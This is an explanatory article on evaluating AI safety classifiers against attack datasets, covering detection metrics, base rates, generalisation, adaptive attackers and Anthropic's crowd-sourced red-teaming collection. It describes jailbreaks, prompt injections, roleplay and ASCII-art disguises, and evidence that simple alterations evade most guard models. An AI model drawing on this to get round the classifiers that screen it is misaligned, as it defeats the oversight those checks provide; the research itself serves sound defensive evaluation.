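# What attack datasets can and cannot show about safety classifiers

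## Safety classifiers and how they are scored on attack datasets

A safety classifier is a model that labels text sent to or produced by an AI system as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place classifiers around their main model and block or reroute any text that a classifier flags. Papers also use the terms guardrail, guard model, detector and supervisor with roughly the same meaning. The usual way to judge a classifier is to run it on an attack dataset, a fixed collection of texts that people or programs wrote to make an AI system misbehave, and measure the percentage it flags, called the detection rate. Researchers disagree about how much this rate shows about attacks outside the dataset.

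Some classifiers are small models that only label texts. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model it protects typically has billions. A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, to judge whether a text is harmful. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) call the first kind specialised and the second generalist in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of such systems.

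### Where a classifier sits

Microsoft, whose Foundry platform hosts AI models for business customers, lists four points at which a classifier can scan text. It can check the user's message before the model receives it and the final answer before the user sees it. With agents, which act through tools such as a search engine or an email account, it can also check what the agent is about to send to a tool and what the tool sends back. The tool's reply is worth checking because a stranger may have written it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers on those models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

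Whoever deploys a classifier decides separately how to handle the text it flags. Microsoft lets customers block flagged text or only annotate it. Anthropic passes most flagged Fable requests to a less capable model and blocks some.

A block by a classifier is different from a refusal by the protected model. Developers also train the main model to decline dangerous requests, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists that training and the classifiers as separate layers of defence. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, programmers who use its models receive a special stop code when a classifier intervenes, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a user can sometimes rephrase and carry on after a refusal, whereas text blocked by an input classifier never reaches the model.

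A classifier may block an exchange that the model would have handled safely. *FreoStream* (2026) separates this problem from over-refusal by the model itself. A classifier may also pass an attack that the model then refuses, so a miss by the classifier does not necessarily lead to harm. Shire and Kim therefore count an attack as successful once it gets past the classifier, and do not measure what the model does next.

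Well-known benchmarks such as JailbreakBench and HarmBench measure whether a model refuses. Researchers sometimes use the same prompts to score a classifier, a practice Waibl and colleagues object to. The prompts were often found by searching for attacks that work on one particular model, so a classifier's score partly depends on which model was attacked.

### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

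A harmful request is a plain request for content that the system should not give. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) splits the typical jailbreak into a template, which is the story or setting that appears to justify the request, and a payload, which is the request itself. The same template can be reused with many payloads.

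A prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the ones it should obey. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in a document, web page or tool output that the model later processes, and the user may be the victim. Microsoft sells separate protection against the two types, which it calls user prompt attacks and document attacks. Its user prompt category also includes jailbreaks.

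People often treat jailbreaks and injections as the same thing, and the categories do overlap. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal (content that the model was trained to refuse) and an injection by its mechanism (untrusted text overriding trusted instructions). A prompt that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though the answer contains nothing a content filter would flag. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no application instructions to override can be a jailbreak without being an injection. Papers also differ on the list of categories. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats attempts to extract hidden system information as a fourth family, while *SoK* counts the extraction of a confidential system prompt as an injection.

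These boundaries determine which answers count as correct. Prompt Guard 2 flags a text only if it explicitly tries to override the model's earlier instructions, and Meta says that whether the prompt is harmful doesn't matter. Waibl and colleagues label by harmful intent, so they mark a harmless question inside a jailbreak template as benign. If that template tells the model to ignore earlier instructions, the same text is an attack under Meta's rule but benign under theirs. A plain request for help with a crime contains nothing for Prompt Guard 2 to flag, but a classifier built to detect harmful content should catch it. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) handles the problem by using separate yes-or-no questions for injection, jailbreak and harmful content, each with its own criteria. When a study runs one classifier on a mixture of all three, a low score may only mean that much of the dataset was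 outside what the classifier was built to detect.

### From a text to a verdict

A classifier might give a short message telling a model to ignore its previous instructions a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator has set the threshold at, for example, 0.5, the verdict is "attack". The evaluator then looks up the label that the dataset's builders gave the message. If the label is also "attack", the result is a true positive (TP). A flagged text labelled harmless is a false positive (FP), an unflagged text labelled "attack" is a false negative (FN), and an unflagged text labelled harmless is a true negative (TN). The evaluator repeats this for every text and counts how many fall into each of the four categories.

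Two of these steps require judgement. The people who build a dataset choose its labels, and evaluators who pool several datasets often accept those labels without checking each one, as Shire and Kim did for most of their material. A wrong label can cause a correct classification to be counted as an error, or an error to be counted as correct.

Evaluators also choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a text. Many keep the default of 0.5. Others pick the threshold that gives the best result on a separate set of labelled texts, then hold it fixed for the real test. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the classifier catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more harmless texts. Companies sometimes want the extra flags. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5 to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. Some classifiers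 return only a verdict with no usable score, so they have no threshold to adjust.

The standard measures follow from the four counts:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the classifier flags. Papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are right.
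- AUC = P(score of a random attack > score of a random harmless text), with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate: F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection).

An attack dataset with no harmless texts yields only true positives and false negatives. The false-positive rate is then undefined, because its denominator is zero, and a classifier that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly warn against reporting only the share of deepfake frauds prevented, since a system could raise it by interrupting every call. Evaluations should therefore report a detection rate together with the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

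### Why rare attacks change the arithmetic

When attacks are rare, a classifier with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which is 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%.

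On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, the same classifier at the same threshold would produce 950 correct flags and 10 false alarms, a precision of 99%. Only the mix has changed. With π for the share of messages that are attacks, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and F matters far more than D. Raising detection from 95% to 100% in the example would lift precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to just under 0.1%, about a tenth of its original value. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that their limiting factor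 was the false alarm rate.

Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on what each flag triggers. They may be tolerable if a weaker model quietly answers instead, but probably not if each flag goes to a human reviewer or suspends an account.

AUC is a popular headline figure because it does not depend on any one threshold, but a classifier with a high AUC can still miss every attack at a low false-positive rate. If every attack scores higher than 98% of harmless messages and lower than the remaining 2%, the AUC is 0.98. Any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags that top 2%, which is 1,998 messages in the example, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the classifier catches no attacks. For this reason some studies, including *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), report the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate.

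The choice of harmless examples also affects a classifier's score. A classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a security manual that discusses prompt injection than a recipe. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a precision figure means little unless the evaluators state which harmless examples they used.

### The ordinary train and test split

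Most classifiers learn from labelled examples and must be tested on different ones, so evaluators usually split the data at random. For example, a researcher might pool ten datasets, shuffle the texts, train the classifier on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the pool into five parts and runs five rounds, each time testing on a different part and training on the other four. Careful researchers also keep all paraphrases of a text on the same side of the split, so that the test set does not contain near-copies of training examples.

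A random split of this kind stops a classifier from scoring well by memorising particular texts. However, each of the ten datasets has its own authors, collection method and format, and the shuffle puts texts from every dataset in both halves. The test therefore measures how well the classifier handles new texts from sources it was trained on.

This matters because a source often contains only attacks or only harmless texts, so any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. Fomin gives the example of a classifier that learns to treat texts formatted like WildJailbreak, a jailbreak collection, as malicious and texts formatted like the Enron company emails as benign. Such a classifier could score very well on the held-back 20% without having learned much about attacks. One way to check for this is the held-out-source test, which keeps an entire source out of training and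 tests the classifier on it.

### Three senses of coverage

Builders of attack datasets often call them broad, which can mean several things. One is that the dataset covers many harmful topics. Waibl and colleagues sort requests into 11 categories, including cyber offence, self-harm and privacy. Another is that it covers many techniques, meaning ways of wording or disguising an attack. Their jailbreak set has 13. A dataset can cover every topic using only plain requests, or apply dozens of disguises to a single request, so breadth of one kind does not imply breadth of the other.

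The third sense is the share of attacks from real attackers that will resemble something in the dataset. This share depends on how often attackers use each category of attack, so counting categories cannot establish it. If w is the share of real attacks that use a given technique and d is the classifier's detection rate on that technique, then the detection rate in use is the sum of w × d over all techniques. A dataset provides estimates of d but not of w, which must come from another source.

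The mix of techniques in a dataset can affect a classifier's score more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a dataset has ten techniques in equal numbers, and a classifier catches every attack that uses the first nine and none that use the tenth. It scores 90%. If 80% of real attackers use the tenth technique, the classifier stops only 20% of attacks, and it could stop even fewer if some attackers used an eleventh technique that the dataset lacks. Equal numbers are a reasonable design choice because they keep one category from dominating the score. Waibl and colleagues gave each harm topic 100 requests in their main set, and they state that the benchmark contains no real deployment traffic. Attacks from a public competition or paid crowd workers have a different mix, which reflects the rules and rewards those people worked under.

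### Average case and worst case

Even if a dataset weighted its attacks perfectly, the detection rate would still be an average. A rate of 95% means that 5% of a certain population of attacks gets through. Robustness in the security sense concerns the worst case, the most effective attack that anyone could find. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as the highest probability of success over all possible texts of a given length. For texts of 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^250 possibilities, and a dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of them. However, they also observe that effective injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies, so a well-chosen dataset can cover more of the effective attacks than the number of possible texts suggests.

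A classifier's average miss rate understates the risk from an attacker who can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding after 14 attempts and a 99% chance after 90. Real attempts are not independent, and an adaptive attacker, who sees how the classifier responds and changes the attack accordingly, should need fewer. Shire and Kim exclude adaptive attackers from their benchmark by assuming that the attacker draws from a fixed distribution and gets no feedback. Fomin also distinguishes tests on unfamiliar datasets, which still measure an average, from tests against worst-case attackers.

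Which measure matters depends on the threat. If many users are pasting prompts they found online, a classifier's average performance on those prompts is close to what the operator needs to know, but it is nearly irrelevant when the threat is one capable person seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak produces one specific behaviour and a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours, but an attack dataset would count each as one missed item.

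## Three views of what a high score shows

Researchers disagree about what a customer may conclude when a vendor announces that its classifier flags 97% of a public attack dataset. People who build broad benchmarks treat the figure as sound evidence for choosing between products, provided the dataset's builders took care. Researchers who study generalisation, meaning how well a classifier handles data unlike its training data, suspect that the figure mostly reflects how closely the dataset resembles that training data. Computer security researchers object that a determined attacker won't use texts from the dataset, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop one. These groups overlap, since some teams have done more than one kind of work.

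### The case for broad benchmarks

A company that deploys a chatbot has to pick a classifier, and without a shared test it must rely on what vendors say about their own products. Waibl and colleagues start from this problem. They describe dozens of classifiers that differ widely in detection, speed and price. They note that one of the few indexes to compare many of them comes from a company that sells classifiers and ranks its own at the top of most categories. An independent test that runs every classifier on the same texts is plainly better than a vendor's ranking.

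Using the same texts makes the comparison fair. If two classifiers are tested on the same thousand items, any difference between their scores comes from the classifiers or from chance, and repeated runs can estimate the chance part. Anyone can rerun the test cheaply when a new product appears. Outsiders can also read the items, dispute a label, or count how many cover self-harm. An attack tuned against one classifier lacks these advantages, because it is a harder test for that classifier than for others. Waibl and colleagues also leave out jailbreaks that an automated search tuned to one target model. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) similarly advises that people write items for tests of language understanding without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the set will over-represent that model's faults.

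Careful construction also deals with some obvious objections. Waibl and colleagues mixed hand-written, collected and machine-written requests so that no single source would dominate. They then used a model that was not part of the test to paraphrase the machine-written requests, in case a classifier recognised the style of a related model.

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores poorly predict performance on real attacks. A buyer who only wants the best classifier needs only the correct ranking, which would stay the same if every classifier scored 15 points lower on real attacks. Buyers also care about price and speed. Waibl and colleagues point out that a classifier that catches 95% of attacks but costs a dollar and adds three seconds per call is no substitute for one that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent in a tenth of a second. Benchmarks also expose specific weaknesses. In their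 benchmark, no deployable system reliably caught requests disguised as ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). Developers can work on that weakness whether or not real attackers often use the trick.

The benchmark builders claim less than vendors who quote them might. Waibl and colleagues call their work a snapshot. It leaves out real traffic, search-generated jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and attacks on agents. They tell buyers to re-evaluate classifiers under their own conditions instead of choosing from a fixed ranking. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez built GuardBench, an earlier benchmark that pools 40 safety datasets, and then treated resistance to altered and adversarial inputs as a separate question that researchers had largely left unexplored. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they report that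 simple alterations are enough to evade most of the classifiers they tested.

### The case that scores measure resemblance

Training and test data from the same source share the same gaps, so the test cannot reveal whether a classifier exploits them. Gardner and colleagues cite a well-known dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in pairs that contradict each other and almost never in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can therefore raise its test score by labelling pairs that contain these words as contradictions, without comparing the two sentences.

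Fomin makes the same case against random splits of pooled attack datasets. By this argument, pooling more sources doesn't help by itself, because a random split of fifty sources still tests the classifier only on sources it saw in training.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* extends the objection to classifiers that people download ready-made. A user who runs one on a public benchmark usually can't tell whether its developers trained it on that benchmark, or on texts generated in the same way, because most developers publish too little about their training data. Even the standard practice of training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other uses test texts that resemble the training texts, since the same process produced both halves. The form of the inputs can also differ between training and use. A classifier that learned from short chat prompts may have to screen an agent's tool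 outputs, which are records and lists with an instruction buried inside. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On*, benchmark scores mostly measure how closely the form of the test inputs resembles the form of the training inputs.

If that is right, the ranking of classifiers may be unreliable too. The benchmark builders' fallback depends on all classifiers' scores dropping by about the same amount on new data. If each classifier does best on data like its own training set, the ranking can change with the test, and a buyer who chose the top scorer may have chosen the wrong one. The operator's own traffic is nearly always a new source, because no public dataset came from that bank's customers or that shop's order system. The useful scores are therefore those on sources not used to train the classifier, preferably ones that resemble the operator's traffic.

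Fomin warns against reading a small drop as a guarantee of safety in deployment, because a held-out-source test does not measure adversarial robustness. The result also depends on which datasets the researcher includes. If the builders of the left-out source used the same methods as the others, the test is too easy. If the sources look nothing like production traffic, the test may overstate or understate how well the classifier will perform in deployment. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses only ready-made attacks from public benchmarks, and calls its detection figures upper bounds because an attacker who targeted a specific classifier would push them lower. It does not qualify its false-positive rates this way, which do not depend on the attacker.

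### The case for testing against adaptive attackers

Security researchers had this argument about image classifiers before chatbots were common. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is truly effective only if no attack gets past it. Showing that it defeats a list of attacks, however long, doesn't establish that.

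A simplified version of their mathematics shows why a dataset score tends to flatter the classifier. For a harmful request r, let W(r) be all the wordings that still convey it. Let f(w) be 1 if the classifier flags wording w and 0 if it doesn't. If a dataset contains one wording of each request, its detection rate is the average of f over those wordings. An attacker who can choose the wording will use one that gets through, if there is one, so the rate that matters is

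worst-case detection = average over r of [ min f(w) for w in W(r) ].

Worst-case detection takes the minimum over all wordings of each request, so the dataset's rate is an upper bound on it for the same requests. In research on images, the attacker may usually change a picture only slightly, but text has no equally natural limit. Malware, which Carlini and colleagues also discuss, is a closer parallel because the attacker may change the program in any way that leaves it working.

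A researcher can estimate a classifier's average performance from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but estimating its worst-case performance is much harder, because someone has to search for the wording that defeats it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts an attack as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defenders have completely specified the defence, so a dataset that predates the classifier can't contain one. Attacks that were adaptive when written also stop being adaptive once the developers change the classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues complain that tests of language model defences now commonly reuse fixed sets of prompts that worked on some earlier model.

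Separate averages for each attack technique can also hide how often an attacker succeeds by trying several techniques. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 100 requests when the attacker uses technique A, and 50 when the attacker uses technique B. If A gets the first 50 requests through and B gets the other 50 through, an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each item by the most successful attack on it, then averaging the scores.

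Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and they keep secret only small things that are easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and test with full knowledge of the model. Nasr and colleagues add that skilled people still routinely beat automated searches for attacks on language models, so a thorough evaluation also needs human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break a model guarded by classifiers, explained the system's architecture to them and told them which of their attempts had succeeded.

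On this view, a fixed benchmark is also an unsafe basis for choosing a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that such a benchmark measures whether a defence recognises known injections, and that a defence chosen for its score can fail once an attacker optimises against it.

The security researchers also make concessions. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale human testing is expensive, that testers vary in skill, and that their figures may not be comparable across defences, which is the comparison a buyer wants to make. They also take their harmful goals from fixed benchmarks, including HarmBench, and adapt only the attacks. They give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. An operator who mostly faces casual misuse may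 care more about the effort. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers were only a subset of possible adversaries and that further testing will probably find vulnerabilities. They also used a fixed set of held-out attacks to measure a later version of their classifiers. Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", so a fixed dataset is still useful for ruling classifiers out.

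### What a miss proves and what a catch proves

All of these researchers can accept that a missed attack proves the classifier has a weakness, while a caught attack proves only that the classifier catches that item. Gardner and colleagues describe their own test sets as having only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there is none. They say similar limits apply to ordinary and adversarial test sets.

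A miss counts as proof even if the attack is old, artificial or unlike real traffic, provided the attack is correctly labelled and is something the classifier is meant to detect. Carlini and colleagues apply a similar rule to attacks in general: beating a defence in a way its designers never claimed to prevent is useful to know about, but it doesn't refute their claim. A single miss doesn't show how many other attacks would get through.

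A high score supports a claim about attacks outside the dataset only if the tester knows what population the dataset samples. Suppose a tester draws n attacks at random from some population and the classifier flags all of them. If its miss rate in that population were m, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. After 1,000 catches in a row, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. This bound applies only to random draws from that population, and an attacker who searches for the remaining misses isn't drawing at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. It has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, so those tests probably wouldn't distinguish it from a system that never fails, although a deliberate search might find the fault.

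The asymmetry also applies to adaptive testing. If a strong attack fails, a better one may exist that the search didn't find, so the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true worst case, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. But a strong adaptive test with full access to the model also gives a conservative estimate of robustness against weaker attackers, who know less and should do no better than the tester. A fixed dataset doesn't give such an estimate, because nobody chose its texts to be the hardest for this particular classifier. Even an unskilled attacker who words things differently might do better than the dataset suggests.

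### Where the views part

What remains in dispute is mostly a matter of fact:

1. What are the attacks a sample of? The step from catches to a miss rate needs a known population. Crowd workers may or may not be a fair stand-in for real attackers.
2. What do broad benchmarks establish about the classifiers they compare? Their builders need the holes and the larger differences to be real, even if the exact percentages are not.
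3. Do scores carry over to datasets left out of training? A small, even drop would leave the benchmark builders' rankings intact. A large and uneven one would undermine them.
4. Why do classifiers miss attacks from unfamiliar datasets? If they have learned the format of their training data, more varied data might help. If the new attacks differ in kind, it might not.
5. How much of a score comes from the threshold and the choice of harmless examples? Two classifiers can differ on paper because one of them simply flags more of everything.
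6. Do scores hold up as attackers change? Security researchers expect them to fall once people start working against a particular classifier. For an operator, much depends on how fast that happens and whether retraining can keep up.

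## How crowd workers' attacks are collected, and what they are a sample of

A tester needs to know who wrote the attacks in a dataset, and under what conditions, to predict from a detection rate how well a classifier will detect new ones. Many attack datasets come from crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks through an online marketplace. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) document unusually well a dataset of 38,961 such attacks on Anthropic's own chat models. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The researchers published the instructions, the pay rates and an anonymous identifier for each worker, so outsiders can tell fairly precisely what the attacks are a sample of.

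### How Anthropic gathered 38,961 attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. It instructed them to chat with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly, to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic gave them a short list of example topics, but they could choose any topic and decide for themselves what counted as "harmful". It also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation.

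Before each conversation, the worker wrote a sentence or two about the planned attack. After each message, the interface showed two replies from the model and the worker chose the more harmful one, so each turn gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. The interface prompted workers for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

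Each task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task and could take on more tasks. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

The interface assigned each worker a model at random and didn't reveal which. There were four kinds. The plain model had no safety measure. The prompted model had read 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The rejection sampling model drafted 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth kind by reinforcement learning to write replies that the preference model rated highly. Each kind came in three sizes, and the numbers of attacks were very uneven:

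| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 46% of all the attacks because Anthropic needed those comparisons to train its preference model. About 70% of the attacks targeted plain or prompted models, which had no safety training beyond the sample conversations. People attacking such a model have little reason to disguise what they want, so the collection probably contains far more undisguised harmful requests than jailbreaks, although papers often use it to test resistance to attack in general.

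### What shaped the sample

About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection is mostly a record of what those people thought of trying, and some of them tried the same thing many times. Ganguli and colleagues found workers using fill-in templates, such as a request for an insult with one blank for the target and another for the insult's first letter. Filling in the blanks differently produces a new attack in seconds. Mechanical Turk paid per set of conversations, so workers who saved time this way earned more per hour.

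Little is known about the workers. Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a demographic survey. About two thirds of those who answered had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population, and none were between 18 and 24. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether different groups wrote different attacks.

Reviewers later tagged a random sample of 1,000 conversations by topic. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were less common. This mix partly reflects the instructions. Workers were asked to elicit "obnoxious" and "offensive" output and encouraged to stay within their own tolerance for disturbing material. That was a sensible way to protect them, but criminals wouldn't necessarily avoid the same topics.

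Some kinds of attack are missing. The models' training data included Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for harmful code. They suggest that experts might have tried it, or that the instructions could have mentioned it. Anthropic staff found that the models trained by reinforcement learning would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character, but no such roleplay attack appears in the release. Roleplay later became one of the best-known kinds of jailbreak. A classifier could flag all 38,961 attacks and still miss every roleplay prompt. Anthropic also removed conversations that appeared to contain personal details such as addresses, which probably shrank a cluster of 916 attempts to extract such details.

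The documentation released with the data warns users not to treat it as a comprehensive set of harms or attacks.

### How the target changes the attacks

Attacks also depend on what the workers are trying to beat. An earlier Facebook project, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), showed this by collecting offensive messages in two ways. The researchers asked one group of crowd workers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. They asked a second group for equally unacceptable messages that a classifier would mark as safe. The second group got two tries at each point, up to five points a round, and saw whether each try had worked. The points had no cash value. After every 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them, and the next round of workers had to beat both the original and the retrained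 version.

Both methods produced 3,000 messages. About 18% of the messages written freely contained profanity, compared with under 3% in every round where workers tried to fool a classifier. Workers trying to fool a classifier also used more negation and figurative language, and relied more on the reader's knowledge of the world.

The difference had a large effect on scores. A classifier trained on all three rounds of freely written messages reached an F1 of 88.0% on new messages of the same kind, but only 13.7% on the third round of messages written to beat a classifier. The classifier trained on the adversarial messages scored 59.9% on that round and 83.7% on the freely written messages. The gap is partly due to workers submitting only messages that had already fooled two classifiers, though the classifier trained on freely written messages was not one of those two.

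Facebook's next collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, introduced in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), targeted a chatbot instead of a classifier. Workers tried to provoke the bot into offensive replies, often by using offensive language themselves or asking inappropriate questions, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The set has 5,784 conversations of up to 14 turns, going by the split sizes in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023).

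Anthropic's collection follows the chatbot design on a larger scale. No classifier screened the messages, so workers had no reason to disguise their requests to get past one. A high detection rate on these messages is therefore evidence of how well a classifier detects people who aren't trying to evade it. In the earlier Facebook experiment, classifiers did much worse once people tried to evade them.

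### What the labels describe

Anthropic's 0 to 4 rating measures how badly the model behaved, in the opinion of the person attacking it. People who reuse the data to score a classifier usually need to know whether a particular text is harmful, which the rating doesn't measure. Workers reported success only about 35% of the time on average, but a failed attempt may still contain a plainly harmful request that the model declined. Not every message in a successful attempt is harmful either, since the attacker may open with small talk and make the harmful request only in the third message.

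The right label therefore depends on which text the classifier reads. A worker might ask an innocent question about chemistry, then ask for help making a drug, and be refused. The first message and the refusal are harmless, but the transcript contains a harmful request. An evaluator who labels the first message of every conversation an "attack" will record a miss when the classifier correctly passes the chemistry question. One who labels replies by whether the conversation was an attack will penalise a classifier for passing refusals. Papers also get the unit wrong when they describe the data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists the set as about 38,000 "comparisons", although each entry is a whole attempt with a transcript.

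Even for the question that the ratings do address, people often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of the 1,000 sampled conversations on the same scale as the original worker. They measured agreement among the four raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

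Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers grouped the ratings into success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. If 35% of the sampled attacks succeeded, two raters would agree by chance 54.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time. A classifier that judged success as well as a typical human rater would then appear wrong on nearly a quarter of the conversations.

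Some of the disagreement comes from missing expertise. Ganguli and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. They didn't know which workers had such expertise.

Automated labels don't remove the problem. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common evaluators, including classifiers and language models used as judges, on the same chatbot replies. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 of these replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies, mostly obvious failures, but split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 replies from one model that the researcher had judged harmless. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.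 The classifier reads only the reply, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look suspicious without the request. The hand labels are one person's judgement, but the results still show that the choice of labelling tool can change which attacks count as successful.

### Classifiers scored on the collection

Every conversation in Anthropic's release is an attack attempt, so measuring a false-positive rate requires harmless examples from elsewhere. The choice of those examples can let a classifier rely on shortcuts. Two published tests used different ones.

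NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that can screen messages by asking a general-purpose language model whether they would break the rules. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) tested it on 100 harmful prompts, drawn at random from those with the top success rating, and 100 harmless ones from Anthropic's Helpful dataset, a companion collection of genuine requests for help. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the judge, screening the input alone blocked 87% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. Screening the output as well raised these figures to 97% and 5%. With the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, they were about 99% and 2%.

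Taking harmless prompts from a companion collection was a good choice, since both sets consist of messages to an Anthropic assistant. But with only 100 prompts of each kind, a measured rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 92%, even if the prompts were independent. Selecting the top-rated attacks also changed the population to those that worked on Anthropic's models in 2021 and 2022, according to the people who wrote them. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests for non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded more often than attempts to elicit offensive language, so the selection probably favours subtler topics. The screening contributed little to the 99% figure, because gpt-3.5-turbo declined 93% of the harmful prompts without any guardrail.

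In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) use the collection mainly to train the classifier of that name, which is small and built for speed. They took 13,000 harmful prompts from what they call Anthropic Red Team and their harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary questions and writing requests. Their best version had a detection rate of 95.9%, but it is unclear what kind of data this was measured on. They list the Anthropic prompts only as training data and draw the harmful test prompts from three other sources, which would make the result a test on unfamiliar data. Yet they present the figure as performance on data resembling the training set.

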